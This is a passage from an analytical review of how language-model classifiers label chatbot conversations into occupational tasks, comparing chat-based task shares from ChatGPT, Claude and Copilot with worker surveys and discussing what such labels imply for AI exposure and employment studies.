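| Error | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where there is none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a real difference | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a real difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% |
| Average error in the size of correctly found differences | 41% | 77% |

Baumann and colleagues combine the first three rows into an overall risk of a wrong conclusion, which averages the error rates for cases with and without a real difference. This risk was 31 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for the small model. GPT-4o missed far fewer real differences but found false ones just as often. The overall risk fell as models improved, and current models are much more capable than any of these, but the first row gives no evidence that a better model would avoid false differences.

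High accuracy did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93 percent on F1, a common measure of accuracy, but still had a 50 percent risk of leading to a wrong conclusion. For several models and tasks, the labels distorted the conclusions more than equally accurate labels with random errors would have, because the models' errors were systematic. For instance, a model might miss right-wing positions more often when they are written in one party's style than in the other's.

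Some of these wrong conclusions come from the scoring method, which counts a result as wrong if it falls on the other side of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Errors were most common for differences close to that threshold. Dashboards have a different problem, because in a sample of a million conversations even a tiny difference between two groups is statistically significant, including one that exists only because the classifier treats their conversations differently.

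The paper's title refers to choosing a model and prompt to get a desired result. For 94 percent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70 percent. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers commit to a model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried. They also found that analyzing 100 human labels, with no model labels, kept false positives to around 10 percent, although such a small sample misses many real differences.

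The style of the prompt, meaning its level of detail and whether it included examples, explained less than 1 percent of the variation in risk that their analysis could account for. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments on wording, because it concerns which style is better on average, and two prompts that are equally good on average can still produce different answers to a particular question.

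### Consistent mistakes

Rerunning the classifier with the same prompt can't reveal an error it makes every time, or whether a different prompt would give a different result. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to pick the 20 most relevant genes from a table. Two similarly worded prompts each gave highly stable lists in repeated runs, but for some models the two prompts' lists had few genes in common.

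Using a second model is a better test, but models are trained on much of the same text and may share the same tendencies. In the study of students' questions, the models agreed slightly more than three human experts did, with a kappa of 0.53 compared with 0.47. The models' labels alone would not have shown how ambiguous one question was. Most of the models labeled it procedural, while the experts variously called it procedural, conceptual and a matter of judgment.

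*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) gives an example from finance, in which models from seven providers scored the same companies' earnings calls. With every provider's scores, a more positive tone went with a better market reaction, while older text-based measures of tone showed no significant relationship. The providers' agreement doesn't show whether the models picked up something real that the older measures missed or all responded to the same misleading feature of the text. For climate risk, the estimated relationship was positive with some providers' scores and negative with others, which at least gives readers a reason not to rely on any one estimate.

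Disagreement between classifiers is therefore more informative than agreement. If two reasonable classifiers give very different shares, at least one share is wrong or the classifiers measure different things. Matching shares can both be wrong, so researchers still have to compare the labels with human judgments or outside records.

### Stable rankings and stable percentages

Rankings often change little even when percentages change too much to be useful. Depending on Microsoft's cutoff for counting an IWA as covered, the share of workers with at least half of their work covered can range from nearly none to nearly all. Yet across cutoffs from 0.001 to 1 percent, occupations' AI applicability scores stayed strongly correlated with the published ones. A stricter cutoff lowers most occupations' scores together, so their order changes much less than their level. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore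 advise readers to compare occupations rather than rely on absolute scores.

But this test varied only the cutoff and kept GPT-4o's labels. It doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same with a different model, which might move conversations from one activity to another instead of lowering every activity's figure together.

A ranking can also be stable overall while individual occupations move a long way. Tomlinson and colleagues compared their full ranking with one based only on which activities people use Copilot for, leaving out task completion and scope. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.88, which means they put about 94 percent of pairs of occupations in the same order. When the researchers added completion and scope, telemarketers rose from 69th to 8th, tax examiners rose from 168th to 32nd, and graphic designers fell from the top 3 percent to the middle of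 the list. A list of the ten most affected jobs, which newspapers tend to print, is therefore much less stable than one would expect from the correlation.

Different models can also give the same direction for a difference but not the same size. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) revisits an experiment on teaching students to write arguments, using eight models instead of human coders to grade the essays. The estimated effect of the teaching was positive with every model's grades, but its size varied substantially.

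Whether reclassification changes the ranking of categories also depends on how far apart they are. In Anthropic's first study, information technology accounted for nearly half of conversations at the top level of the tree, creative and cultural work for about 20 percent, and business and finance for about 15 percent. If a new classifier moved 6 percentage points from one category to another, information technology would still be far ahead, but business could overtake creative work.

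Comparisons between groups are safer than absolute percentages only if the classifier makes the same errors in each group. Reiter and colleagues recommend testing this before interpreting a difference or a trend. For example, a company comparing chat and API traffic could relabel a sample of each with a second model and check whether the gap stays the same. A 5-point rise in both shares would leave the gap unchanged, but if only the API share rises, part of the published gap may come from the classifier.

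## How chat-based task shares compare with workers' own reports

Testing whether task shares match what people use AI for at work requires data from outside the chat logs, because reclassifying conversations only shows how stable the labels are. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked a national sample of US workers which of their tasks they do with generative AI, and compared the answers with the task shares for ChatGPT, Claude and Bing Copilot. The survey results and the three sets of chat-based shares all agreed poorly with one another. David Deming, one of the four economists who wrote the paper, also helped build one of the chat-based measures as a co-author of OpenAI's 2025 study.

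### Ten activities per worker

The Real-Time Population Survey is an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that copies many of its questions from the CPS, the official monthly household survey. Bick and colleagues used four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 respondents. Together the waves covered nearly 14,000 workers.

Workers can't answer questions about thousands of tasks, so the researchers used each worker's occupation to shorten the list. Respondents typed a job title and could choose from suggestions covering more than 40,000 titles. For the about 60 percent of workers who didn't choose one, software proposed the five most likely occupations. Letting workers make the final choice removes some of the guesswork that survey coders face. The researchers excluded the about 4 percent of workers who rejected every option.

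Each worker then saw the ten DWAs most important to their occupation, based on O*NET's ratings, and ticked the ones they perform, 4.7 on average. Workers who use generative AI on the job also ticked the activities for which they "regularly use" it.

These answers give an adoption rate for each activity, which is the percentage of workers doing the activity who use AI for it. The highest rate, 61 percent, is for reading documents to gather technical information. The answers also give a survey version of the task share. Each pair of a worker and an activity that AI helps them do counts once, and an activity's share is the percentage of all pairs that include it.

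### Low correlations, similar rankings

To compare the four sources, Bick and colleagues converted each one to shares of the 332 intermediate work activities (IWAs). The chat data came from OpenAI's February 2026 Signals release, Anthropic's March 2025 release, and the user-goal labels in Tomlinson and colleagues' Copilot study. For Claude, they divided each task statement's share equally among the detailed work activities (DWAs) linked to it, then summed the DWA shares within each IWA.

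| Sources compared | 332 IWAs | 332 IWAs, ranks only | 37 broader activities | 9 broadest activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

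A correlation of 1 would mean that the shares in one source rise in exact proportion to those in the other, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The rank correlations compare only the order of the shares. They are much higher because a few very large shares dominate the ordinary correlations. For instance, editing has a share of 15.1 percent in the ChatGPT data and 0.1 percent in the survey, and this gap accounts for half of the total squared difference between the two sources. For Claude and Copilot, a single IWA accounts for more than 60 percent of the squared difference from the survey.

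The sources agree moderately well about which activities are common and which are rare, but disagree sharply about how large the largest categories are. Those are the categories people usually quote from a dashboard. Some of the agreement is to be expected, because hardly anyone uses a chatbot to drive a truck or move boxes.

Use is also far more concentrated in the chat data than in the survey. The ten largest IWAs account for 46 percent of use in the Claude data, 53 percent in the ChatGPT data and 61 percent in the Copilot data, compared with 22 percent in the survey. Each source has a different top IWA, as the next table shows. The table's last two columns give the percentage of US workers whose occupation includes the activity, according to O*NET, and the survey's adoption rate.

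| IWA (name shortened) | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Survey | Workers | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 45.1% |
| Designing software and computer systems | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 11.5% | 51.9% |
| Gathering information | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 0.5% | 6.6% | 35.1% |
| Directing an organization's operations | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 43.0% | 33.5% |

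If the sources differed only because classifiers confuse neighboring activities, the differences would shrink as categories were merged. The correlation between ChatGPT and Claude does rise, from 0.38 to 0.94, when only nine categories remain. But their correlations with the survey level off below 0.6, and Copilot still differs from all the other sources. The 0.94 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one or two large categories can determine a correlation across nine. Nine categories are also too few to answer most questions about jobs.

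### Why editing looks so large

O*NET describes work occupation by occupation, so its tasks often combine a basic activity with the purpose it serves in a job. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot for help analyzing data for a research project. O*NET would classify this as "Research topics in area of expertise", one of the ten most important detailed work activities (DWAs) for that occupation. But the conversation may contain only some data and a question about them. A classifier without information about the user's occupation could easily choose the DWA for analyzing data to identify trends, which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

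Editing works the same way. Far more than 2.4 percent of workers edit text, but O*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. When a lawyer pastes in a clause and asks for clearer wording, the request fits "Edit written materials or documents" well. The classifier can therefore put conversations from lawyers, nurses and sales managers in a category that O*NET reserves for a few occupations, instead of under the tasks O*NET lists for their own jobs. Bick and colleagues call such categories catch-alls.

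The developers' instructions encourage labeling by activity rather than domain. In the prompt that Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-4o, one example has a user asking the chatbot to spellcheck a research paper, and the correct label is "Edit written materials or documents". In O*NET, the user's goal would more naturally fall under preparing research papers. The inclusive matching rule that Somerstep and colleagues used also prioritizes activity over domain. Labeling by activity is therefore partly a design choice, and better models will not remove it by following such instructions more closely.

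Microsoft's data on business customers show the same excess, and they include little personal use that could confound the comparison. Counts and colleagues estimate that 82 to 89 percent of M365 Copilot Chat use is for work. They compared its task shares with those of work in banking, consulting and manufacturing, which they estimated from employment figures and O*NET. Editing took up a far larger share of Copilot use than of the estimated work in any of the three industries. They presume this is because people edit in many jobs, while O*NET lists editing as an activity for only a few, such as copy editing.

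They also grouped users by job title and sorted their prompts by intent, using a list that isn't based on O*NET. Refining existing content made up 17 percent of prompts from software and IT staff and 38 percent of those from people in real estate and property management. The shares for the seven other groups they highlight fell in between. These results are consistent with editing being part of nearly every office job.

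Catch-all labels can also make other work seem untouched by AI. Of the 238 IWAs that Counts and colleagues found in banking, 140 did not appear in their Copilot data, including "Negotiate contracts or agreements". These missing activities make up an estimated 37 percent of the industry's work. Some of the gaps may be room for adoption to grow, as Counts and colleagues see them, but a banker who asks Copilot to reword a contract offer is probably already using AI for negotiation, with the request counted as editing.

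### A task share is not an adoption rate

Even with perfect labels, a large task share would not mean that a large percentage of the workers who do the task use AI for it. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* for Signals defines its figures as shares of messages, and the number of messages about a task depends on more than adoption. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about task *t* as a product:

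Cₜ = ωₜ × aₜ × nₜ

Here ωₜ is the task's prevalence, meaning its share of all work in the economy. The adoption rate is aₜ, and nₜ is the number of chats it takes to help with the task once. Dividing by the total number of chats, C, gives the task share:

cₜ = ωₜ × aₜ × nₜ / C

The total is the same for every task, so it cancels when one share is divided by another:

cₜ / cₛ = (ωₜ / ωₛ) × (aₜ / aₛ) × (nₜ / nₛ)

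For example, suppose 200 people at a company each write a report and 100 others each prepare a budget. If 40 percent of each group uses AI, that is 80 people writing reports and 40 preparing budgets. If each report takes five messages and each budget takes two, the log contains 400 messages about reports and 80 about budgets. Report writing then has five times the task share of budgeting, although the same percentage of each group uses AI. If the company counted conversations instead of messages, and each person had only one conversation, the ratio would be two to one.

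A task can have a higher rate of AI use among the workers who do it and still have a smaller survey share. In the survey, 45 percent of workers who edit use AI for that task, compared with 34 percent of workers who direct organizational operations. Yet directing operations has a survey share of 4.1 percent and editing only 0.1 percent, because far more people direct operations as part of their jobs.

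Bick and colleagues suggest that researchers could adjust each task's share of chats for how common the task is among workers, using O*NET's importance ratings and employment figures. This would help only if the chat labels matched tasks to occupations the way O*NET does. ChatGPT's editing share comes from people in all kinds of jobs, while O*NET's prevalence figure covers only the 2.4 percent of workers in occupations that list editing. Dividing the chat share by the prevalence figure would therefore make those workers look like extremely heavy users.

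Task shares can still contribute to an estimate of AI's effect on productivity. If every task took the same number of chats, the overall gain would be

overall gain = a × Σ cₜ gₜ

where *a* is the share of all work that AI assists and gₜ is the productivity gain when AI helps with task *t*. If AI assists 20 percent of work and the gains, weighted by task share, average 25 percent, total output rises by 5 percent. The chat logs provide only the weights. The 20 percent has to come from a source that also covers people who don't use AI, such as a survey.

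### Other explanations for the gap

The low correlations may have causes other than catch-all labels. If those labels were the only cause, the three chat sources should resemble one another, because none of the classifiers knew the user's occupation. But the most common activity is editing in ChatGPT, software design in Claude and information gathering in Copilot. Still, the order of activities is more similar between any two platforms than between a platform and the survey. This could be because the classifiers label conversations by activity, or because heavy chatbot users do similar kinds of work on every platform.

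A second Microsoft study suggests that much of the variation between platforms is real. Under nearly the same classification procedure, writing and editing made up more than 20 percent of user goals in M365 Copilot, while editing made up only 1.6 percent in the free Bing chatbot. The small changes in procedure may have contributed, but people probably use an assistant inside office software differently from a chatbot attached to a search engine.

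In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) put more emphasis on who the users are. They found that no platform's measure had a rank correlation above 0.33 with the number of people employed in each occupation. Computer and mathematical occupations generated 32 percent of conversations in Anthropic's consumer product and 52 percent of enterprise API use. The same kind of classifier labeled both, so Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to the user base. But people also use chats and APIs for different purposes, and a classifier may make different mistakes on each kind of text. Yin and Ogut consider their explanation compatible with the one about catch-all labels, since which workers use a platform is a separate matter from how their conversations are labeled.

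The sources also cover different periods. The Copilot conversations end in September 2024, almost a year before the first survey wave. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that the share of workers using AI on the job rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026. The Claude data came from an early edition of Anthropic's series, although Anthropic had published several later editions by the time the survey paper appeared. People who started using AI in between may well use it for different things than earlier users.

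The survey asked only about activities at work, while the Claude and Copilot data include some conversations unrelated to work. For ChatGPT, OpenAI releases monthly IWA shares for both work-related messages and all messages, so researchers can measure how much personal use changes the task shares.

How often people use AI for a task may explain the Claude result fairly well. A programmer who consults Claude fifty times a day and one who consults it once a week each count once in the survey if both call their use regular. Software design's share of the Claude data is about eight times its share in the survey. Programmers' preference for Claude and their long, frequent sessions could produce a gap that large even if every label were correct.

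That explanation is much less plausible for editing, whose share is about 150 times as large in the ChatGPT data as in the survey. The limit of ten activities per worker accounts for part of the gap. The survey's adoption rates imply that AI helps with roughly a fifth of all the activities workers reported. Given that figure and editing's adoption rate of 45 percent, editing's survey share of 0.1 percent means that only about 0.2 percent of workers reported editing as part of their job. The occupations of 2.4 percent of workers include editing, but presumably many of these workers didn't see it among their ten activities. If all of them had reported it, its survey share would still be only about 1 percent. Catch-all labels are the most obvious candidate for explaining the rest of the gap.

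### Weaknesses of the survey

The survey's list of activities shapes workers' answers, so the survey isn't a neutral standard for judging the chat data. For example, a nurse who uses ChatGPT to polish shift reports can select editing only if it is one of the ten activities shown. Otherwise, the nurse can select something about patient records or nothing at all. The survey is therefore as biased toward the purpose of the work as the chat classifiers are toward the activity itself, such as editing.

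In earlier survey waves, which asked directly about basic activities, writing was the most common use of AI, as it is in OpenAI's data. This is good evidence that "editing" often correctly describes the text of a ChatGPT conversation, but it is a mistake to treat it as the task that O*NET lists for editors.

The answers also depend on memory and on what each person means by "regularly". Respondents may leave out AI they don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as lower bounds.

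The respondents belong to a commercial panel of about 15 million people who take surveys for rewards. The researchers weighted the sample to match the working population on age, education, occupation and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. People who take online surveys may be more comfortable with new software than others in the same job. But the survey's figures for ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that sampled home addresses at random.

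Some of the survey's detailed results look odd, such as the finding that 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers and 61 percent of construction equipment operators use AI at work. Bick and colleagues suggest that the occupations with unexpectedly high adoption tend to give workers more autonomy. Small samples may also explain the odd results, since the paper reports rates for occupations with as few as 20 respondents. At that sample size, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

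Sampling error can't explain the low correlations, however. Adoption rates for IWAs in the November 2025 wave had correlations of 0.73 to 0.76 with those in the other waves. Random error in one measure multiplies its correlation with another by the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.75, that is about 0.87, so random error would lower a correlation of 0.80 to 0.69, not to 0.11.

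Bick and colleagues conclude that the way classifiers assign chats to tasks is a central source of the disagreement, but say they can't determine how much it contributes compared with other differences, such as who uses each platform. To separate the effect of classification from those differences, a researcher would need survey answers and conversations from the same workers. The researcher could then give the classifier each worker's occupation and count how many editing labels changed.

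OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published in July 2026, linked messages to users' self-reported occupations. It classified 61.5 percent of work-related messages as generic, meaning that they concerned tasks shared by many occupations, such as writing emails. Knowing a user's occupation therefore doesn't always reveal what a particular email is for.

### Lists of activities instead of occupational tasks

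Bick and colleagues suggest that chat data may be better suited to a list of basic activities, possibly outside O*NET. A classifier would then have to identify only what the text usually shows. Counts and colleagues, for example, used intent categories that combined some a language model had derived from WildChat with others proposed by Microsoft's product managers. Almost a quarter of M365 Copilot prompts were requests to edit text, a label that doesn't assign editing to any occupation.

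If every company uses its own list of task categories, researchers can't compare the results directly. To compare M365 Copilot with ChatGPT, Counts and colleagues had to match their categories to OpenAI's by hand. For example, they counted analyzing Excel data as "technical help", but another researcher could reasonably have put it in a different category.

In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) built a more general alternative from O*NET. They used a language model to split its tasks and work activities into verb-object pairs, so "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" became three activities. This produced 40,825 pairs, of which 15,989 were distinct. The researchers arranged these in a hierarchy under 1,113 more general activities, such as "Decide" and "Clean". They started from WordNet, a database of word meanings, then revised the hierarchy by hand with some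 help from language models.

Cai and colleagues' hierarchy corrects some of O*NET's odd groupings. O*NET puts inspecting equipment, inspecting operational processes and taking equipment apart to inspect it under three different top-level activities. The hierarchy puts all three under "Inspect", so the share for inspection would include them.

Their classification rule, which selects the most specific activity that fully covers what the AI system does, also suits conversations that lack context. A classifier using this rule on chats could stop at "Write" when a message doesn't show what kind of document the user is writing. A classifier that has to choose an O*NET task must assign a purpose even when the text doesn't indicate one.

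Cai and colleagues used the hierarchy to classify 13,275 AI applications and, by hand, 66 types of robots, but they have not tried it on conversations. Applications are probably easier to classify because developers write descriptions of what each one does. To check accuracy, seven of the researchers classified only 30 applications, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. They rated 81 percent of the final model's labels as at least as good as their own, but they had read the model's reasons before rating them. Different versions of the classifier agreed with each other more than with people, so they probably share tendencies that people don't.

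Basic activities can overlap too. "Create content" and "Write content" are separate entries in the hierarchy, and both are among the 20 with the most AI applications. A request for a blog post could fit either, so the shares would still depend on which one the classifier tends to choose. Broader categories such as "Create information" avoid this particular choice but describe the work in much less detail.

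The larger drawback of a list of activities is that it loses the connection to jobs, which is the main reason economists want to use O*NET. Cai and colleagues link each activity to the O*NET tasks that contain it, but many activities occur in several tasks, so the links often can't identify an occupation. A company could get much of the benefit without a new list by continuing to publish shares for IWAs and presenting them only as activities. The 15.1 percent share for editing would then measure only what people ask ChatGPT to do, and economists would need another source to learn which workers are asking.

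## What task labels say about the user's occupation

Handa and colleagues report that 37.2 percent of queries fall under computer and mathematical occupations. They calculate this by assigning each task's conversations to the occupations that include that task, dividing them equally when several occupations share it.

### Dividing a task among occupations

Equal division ignores how many people work in each occupation. If two occupations share a task with 1,000 conversations, it assigns 500 to each, even if one has a hundred times as many workers as the other.

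| | Workers | Equal split | Per 1,000 workers | Split by employment | Per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large occupation | 500,000 | 500 | 1 | 990 | 2 |
| Small occupation | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 | 2 |

The equal split makes workers in the small occupation appear to use Claude 100 times as much as those in the large one, even if both groups use it at the same rate. Splitting by employment removes this distortion, but it assumes workers in both occupations do the task equally often and are equally likely to use Claude for it.

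Assigning a conversation to the task's occupation instead of the user's doesn't change the total for a major group if both occupations belong to it. It matters much more for rankings of individual occupations and anything calculated from them. For example, Handa and colleagues matched each occupation's conversations to its median wage and found that use peaks in the upper quartile of wages. With this method, a receptionist who asks Claude to repair a script may be counted as earning a programmer's wage.

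*AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) defines a task's exposure as its share of Claude queries, adds up these shares by occupation, and combines the results with public survey data to estimate exposure by race and gender. The estimate for women depends on which occupations women work in and which tasks Claude users ask about, and it requires no evidence that women in those occupations use Claude.

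### Dietitians' tasks and people planning dinner

A nutrition question counts under dietitians' tasks even if the person asking is planning dinner. Handa and colleagues classified 23 percent of screened conversations as non-work, including such personal requests. That group also includes requests about automated trading strategies, which they counted under financial analysts' tasks.

The 23 percent non-work rate is an average, and the rate probably varies a great deal between tasks. If only 10 percent of the conversations under computer and mathematical occupations were non-work, the rate for all other conversations would have to be about 31 percent. For occupations that advise the public, the rate could be much higher. "Offer gastroenterology and digestive health advice" was among the tasks with the highest percentage of conversations in which people were learning something. Some of those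 people may have been doctors, but patients seem more likely.

Personal use can still affect an occupation. If people plan their meals with Claude instead of paying a dietitian, demand for dietitians could fall even if no dietitian uses Claude. A large share of conversations labeled with dietitians' tasks could therefore mean that dietitians are getting more done or that they are losing clients.

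Removing non-work conversations solves only part of the problem. A shop owner who asks about sales tax is working, but isn't an accountant.

### Messages from people with known jobs

In *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI compared the tasks in more than 800,000 work-related messages with the senders' stated occupations. The senders were US users who gave a department or role when signing up for ChatGPT Business, a plan for companies. OpenAI kept those whose answers fit exactly one of eight groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales.

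A model assigned each message to an IWA after reading it with up to nine earlier messages. It then chose a DWA from that IWA or from the five IWAs with the most similar titles. To decide which DWAs belong to each group's work, OpenAI matched the group to detailed SOC occupations, weighted them by employment, and collected the activities that O*NET links to them. It also accepted any DWA whose embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with that of a DWA already on the list.

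OpenAI labeled a message generic if its activity resembled the work of most of the groups. Staff also moved some activities into this category by hand, including editing written materials. The results were:

- 61.5 percent of messages were generic.
- 21.8 percent concerned the user's own occupation.
- 16.8 percent concerned another occupation.

Excluding generic messages, 43.5 percent of messages were for other occupations (16.8 / (16.8 + 21.8)). This share was highest in customer experience (77 percent) and design (75 percent), followed by human resources (69 percent), legal (56 percent) and marketing (53 percent). It was below half in engineering, finance and sales.

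These percentages describe the tasks that users in a known occupation bring. A dashboard reader has to infer the occupation from the task, and how reliable that inference is depends on who uses the platform. On average, engineering tasks made up 7.4 percent of messages from the other seven groups. Suppose they make up 30 percent of engineers' messages. If engineers send half of all messages on a platform, they send about 80 percent of the messages about engineering. If they send only a tenth of all messages, that share falls to about 31 percent.

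The sample may also exaggerate how often people do other occupations' work. OpenAI took the roles from ChatGPT Business but the messages from the same people's individual accounts. Someone might use the company account for their main job and the individual one for a side business or an unfamiliar task. An unusually large amount of the work in their messages would then be outside their occupation, even if every label were correct. But OpenAI excluded specific tasks from outside the eight groups, such as healthcare, so a marketer's messages about medical work don't count as another occupation's work.

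### New work or misrouted messages

OpenAI interprets the 16.8 percent as "task crossover", meaning that people use AI for work historically associated with other jobs. For example, a salesperson might explore a customer dataset instead of giving it to an analyst. But some of these messages may concern the sender's own job and have been mistakenly assigned to another occupation.

Differences between small and large workspaces offer some support for OpenAI's interpretation. Among users with typical message volumes, other occupations' tasks made up 18.9 percent of messages in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3 percent in those with more than 100. People in small firms have fewer specialists to ask, so they may turn to ChatGPT instead. A classifier with the same error rate everywhere would not produce this difference. But OpenAI didn't adjust the comparison for occupation, so small workspaces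 may have more users from occupational groups with high rates. The pattern also didn't hold consistently among the heaviest users, and people in small firms probably had more varied jobs before chatbots existed.

The tasks suggest that at least some messages are assigned to the wrong occupation. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in all seven other groups, and was most prominent in sales. But a salesperson who calculates the price of a discounted order is doing sales work. Creating marketing materials accounted for 13.6 percent of designers' marketing-related messages, but many designers are hired to make those materials. In these cases, the classifier may have identified the activity correctly, and the O*NET-based list of what salespeople and designers do may be wrong.

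The boundaries affect the numbers. OpenAI reports crossover of 11 to 30 percent in the eight groups, but also says that 35.2 percent of designers' messages involve other occupations' work. The second figure may be higher because that analysis assigns each activity to a single occupation, whereas the main categories allow an activity to belong to several.

The next table shows how moving five percentage points between categories would change the 43.5 percent.

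| Assumption | Own occupation | Another occupation | Other occupations' share of specific messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 21.8 | 16.8 | 43.5% |
| 5 points of "another" were really the user's own work | 26.8 | 11.8 | 31% |
| 5 points of "another" were really generic | 21.8 | 11.8 | 35% |
| 5 points of "own" were really another occupation's work | 16.8 | 21.8 | 56% |

Five points is one message in 20, a small error rate given how often people and classifiers disagree about work activities. OpenAI's staff reassigned some activities by hand when another occupation was clearly a better match, but *Work at the Frontier* gives no error rate for the labels of individual messages. The case in the last row is also possible, because the similarity rule can count another occupation's task as the user's own. The 43.5 percent figure is therefore much less certain than one might expect from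 a sample of 800,000 messages.

The most direct way to distinguish between the two interpretations would be to ask a sample of users, soon after they send a message, what they were working on and who would normally have done it. OpenAI could also change the 0.80 cutoff and give the classifier the user's role, then count how many messages change category. This would identify the ambiguous messages, but a model given the information that a user is a designer may label too many of their messages as design.

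Even if people are doing other occupations' work, AI may not be the reason. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot tell how the same people would have divided their work without AI. Finding out would require a record of their tasks before they had ChatGPT, or a comparison with similar workers who got access later.

### How chat data become exposure scores

Economists often use chat data to score occupations by exposure to AI, then check whether employment or wages changed more in occupations with high scores. The employment data cover only people who hold those jobs, but the scores are based on all conversations about the jobs' tasks, including any started by people who don't hold those jobs.

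Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), at Anthropic, built a score called observed exposure. It starts from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task counts as covered if it both meets that threshold and appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Automated use gets full weight, and collaborative use with Claude gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time spent on each. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers are in occupations with none.

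Massenkoff and McCrory found that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth through 2034 were 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10 percentage points of coverage. There was no such relationship with the Eloundou ratings alone, so this result depends on the Claude data. Massenkoff and McCrory's results on actual employment were weaker. They found no detectable increase in unemployment in highly exposed occupations, and a barely statistically significant 14 percent fall in the rate at which young workers started jobs in them.

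The projections are also not a fully independent check on exposure scores. According to a BLS presentation, the agency's staff used scores from Felten and colleagues, and later from Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations to research for AI effects.

Yin and Ogut tested how much such results depend on the platform by comparing ten scores based on Claude or Copilot data, using the same employment data and statistical method for each. The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. When they replaced each occupation's share of conversations with its share of US employment, the link between Massenkoff and McCrory's measure and projected job growth shrank by 45 percent. The top-ranked occupations changed from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

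Yin and Ogut attribute these differences mainly to which workers use each platform. But they infer users' occupations from the task labels. If the classifier labels an office clerk's spreadsheet question as programming, they count the clerk as a programmer. Their adjustment therefore corrects for a mixture of who the users are and how the classifier labels their conversations. The adjusted ranking is useful for seeing how much the employment weights matter, but it doesn't show how much clerks or cashiers use AI.

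### Which employment findings depend on the labels

The best-known study of AI and young workers depends on chat labels for only one of its main findings. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, and found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The August 2026 revision put the gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations at 19 percent. The main analysis uses the Eloundou ratings, so the gap does not depend on Claude labels. Ranking occupations by Claude use gave a similar pattern in the 2025 version. Both analyses also depend on how ADP matches job titles to occupation codes, which can introduce the same kinds of error as survey coding.

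The finding that employment fell mainly where AI automates tasks, and not where it helps people do them, does depend on the labels. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took the automation and augmentation percentages from Anthropic's index. In the 2025 version of their paper, they report that occupations in the most automated group averaged 0.73 percent of Claude conversations each, compared with 0.05 percent in the least automated group. Ranking occupations by automation therefore also partly ranks them by how much people use Claude for those occupations' tasks. The results were similar when they excluded occupations with little Claude use, so a few stray conversations are less likely to have produced the pattern.

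The automation labels may also partly reflect the type of work. Handa and colleagues define two kinds of automation, and the vast majority of conversations in one of them, "feedback loop", involved coding and debugging. The labels describe how the user works with Claude, and the user may not work in the occupation the task is assigned to. If taxpayers ask Claude to fill in forms, accountants' tasks will look automated even if accountants use Claude only to check their work.

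The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates both analyses, using the Eloundou ratings for exposure and the latest Anthropic data for automation and augmentation. A change in Anthropic's classifier could therefore move occupations between the automation groups and change the employment trend shown for each group, even if no one's job had changed.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise before ChatGPT's launch. Its main analysis uses the Eloundou ratings, with Anthropic's labels only as a check. Scores based on either automation or augmentation gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude data. Calculating these scores assumes that a task's chance of automation is the same whatever the occupation of the person doing it. That may be reasonable for debugging, but it would miss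 a difference between how accountants and their clients use AI for tax forms.

Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that the mix of US occupations was changing only slightly faster than in the past and that the change began before generative AI became widespread. This is the Budget Lab's main result, and it doesn't require chat labels. The researchers also found no clear relationship between employment and measures of exposure, automation or augmentation. This second result is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect, because errors in the automation and augmentation measures could hide a relationship. The researchers called for better usage data.

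### Wages and workflows

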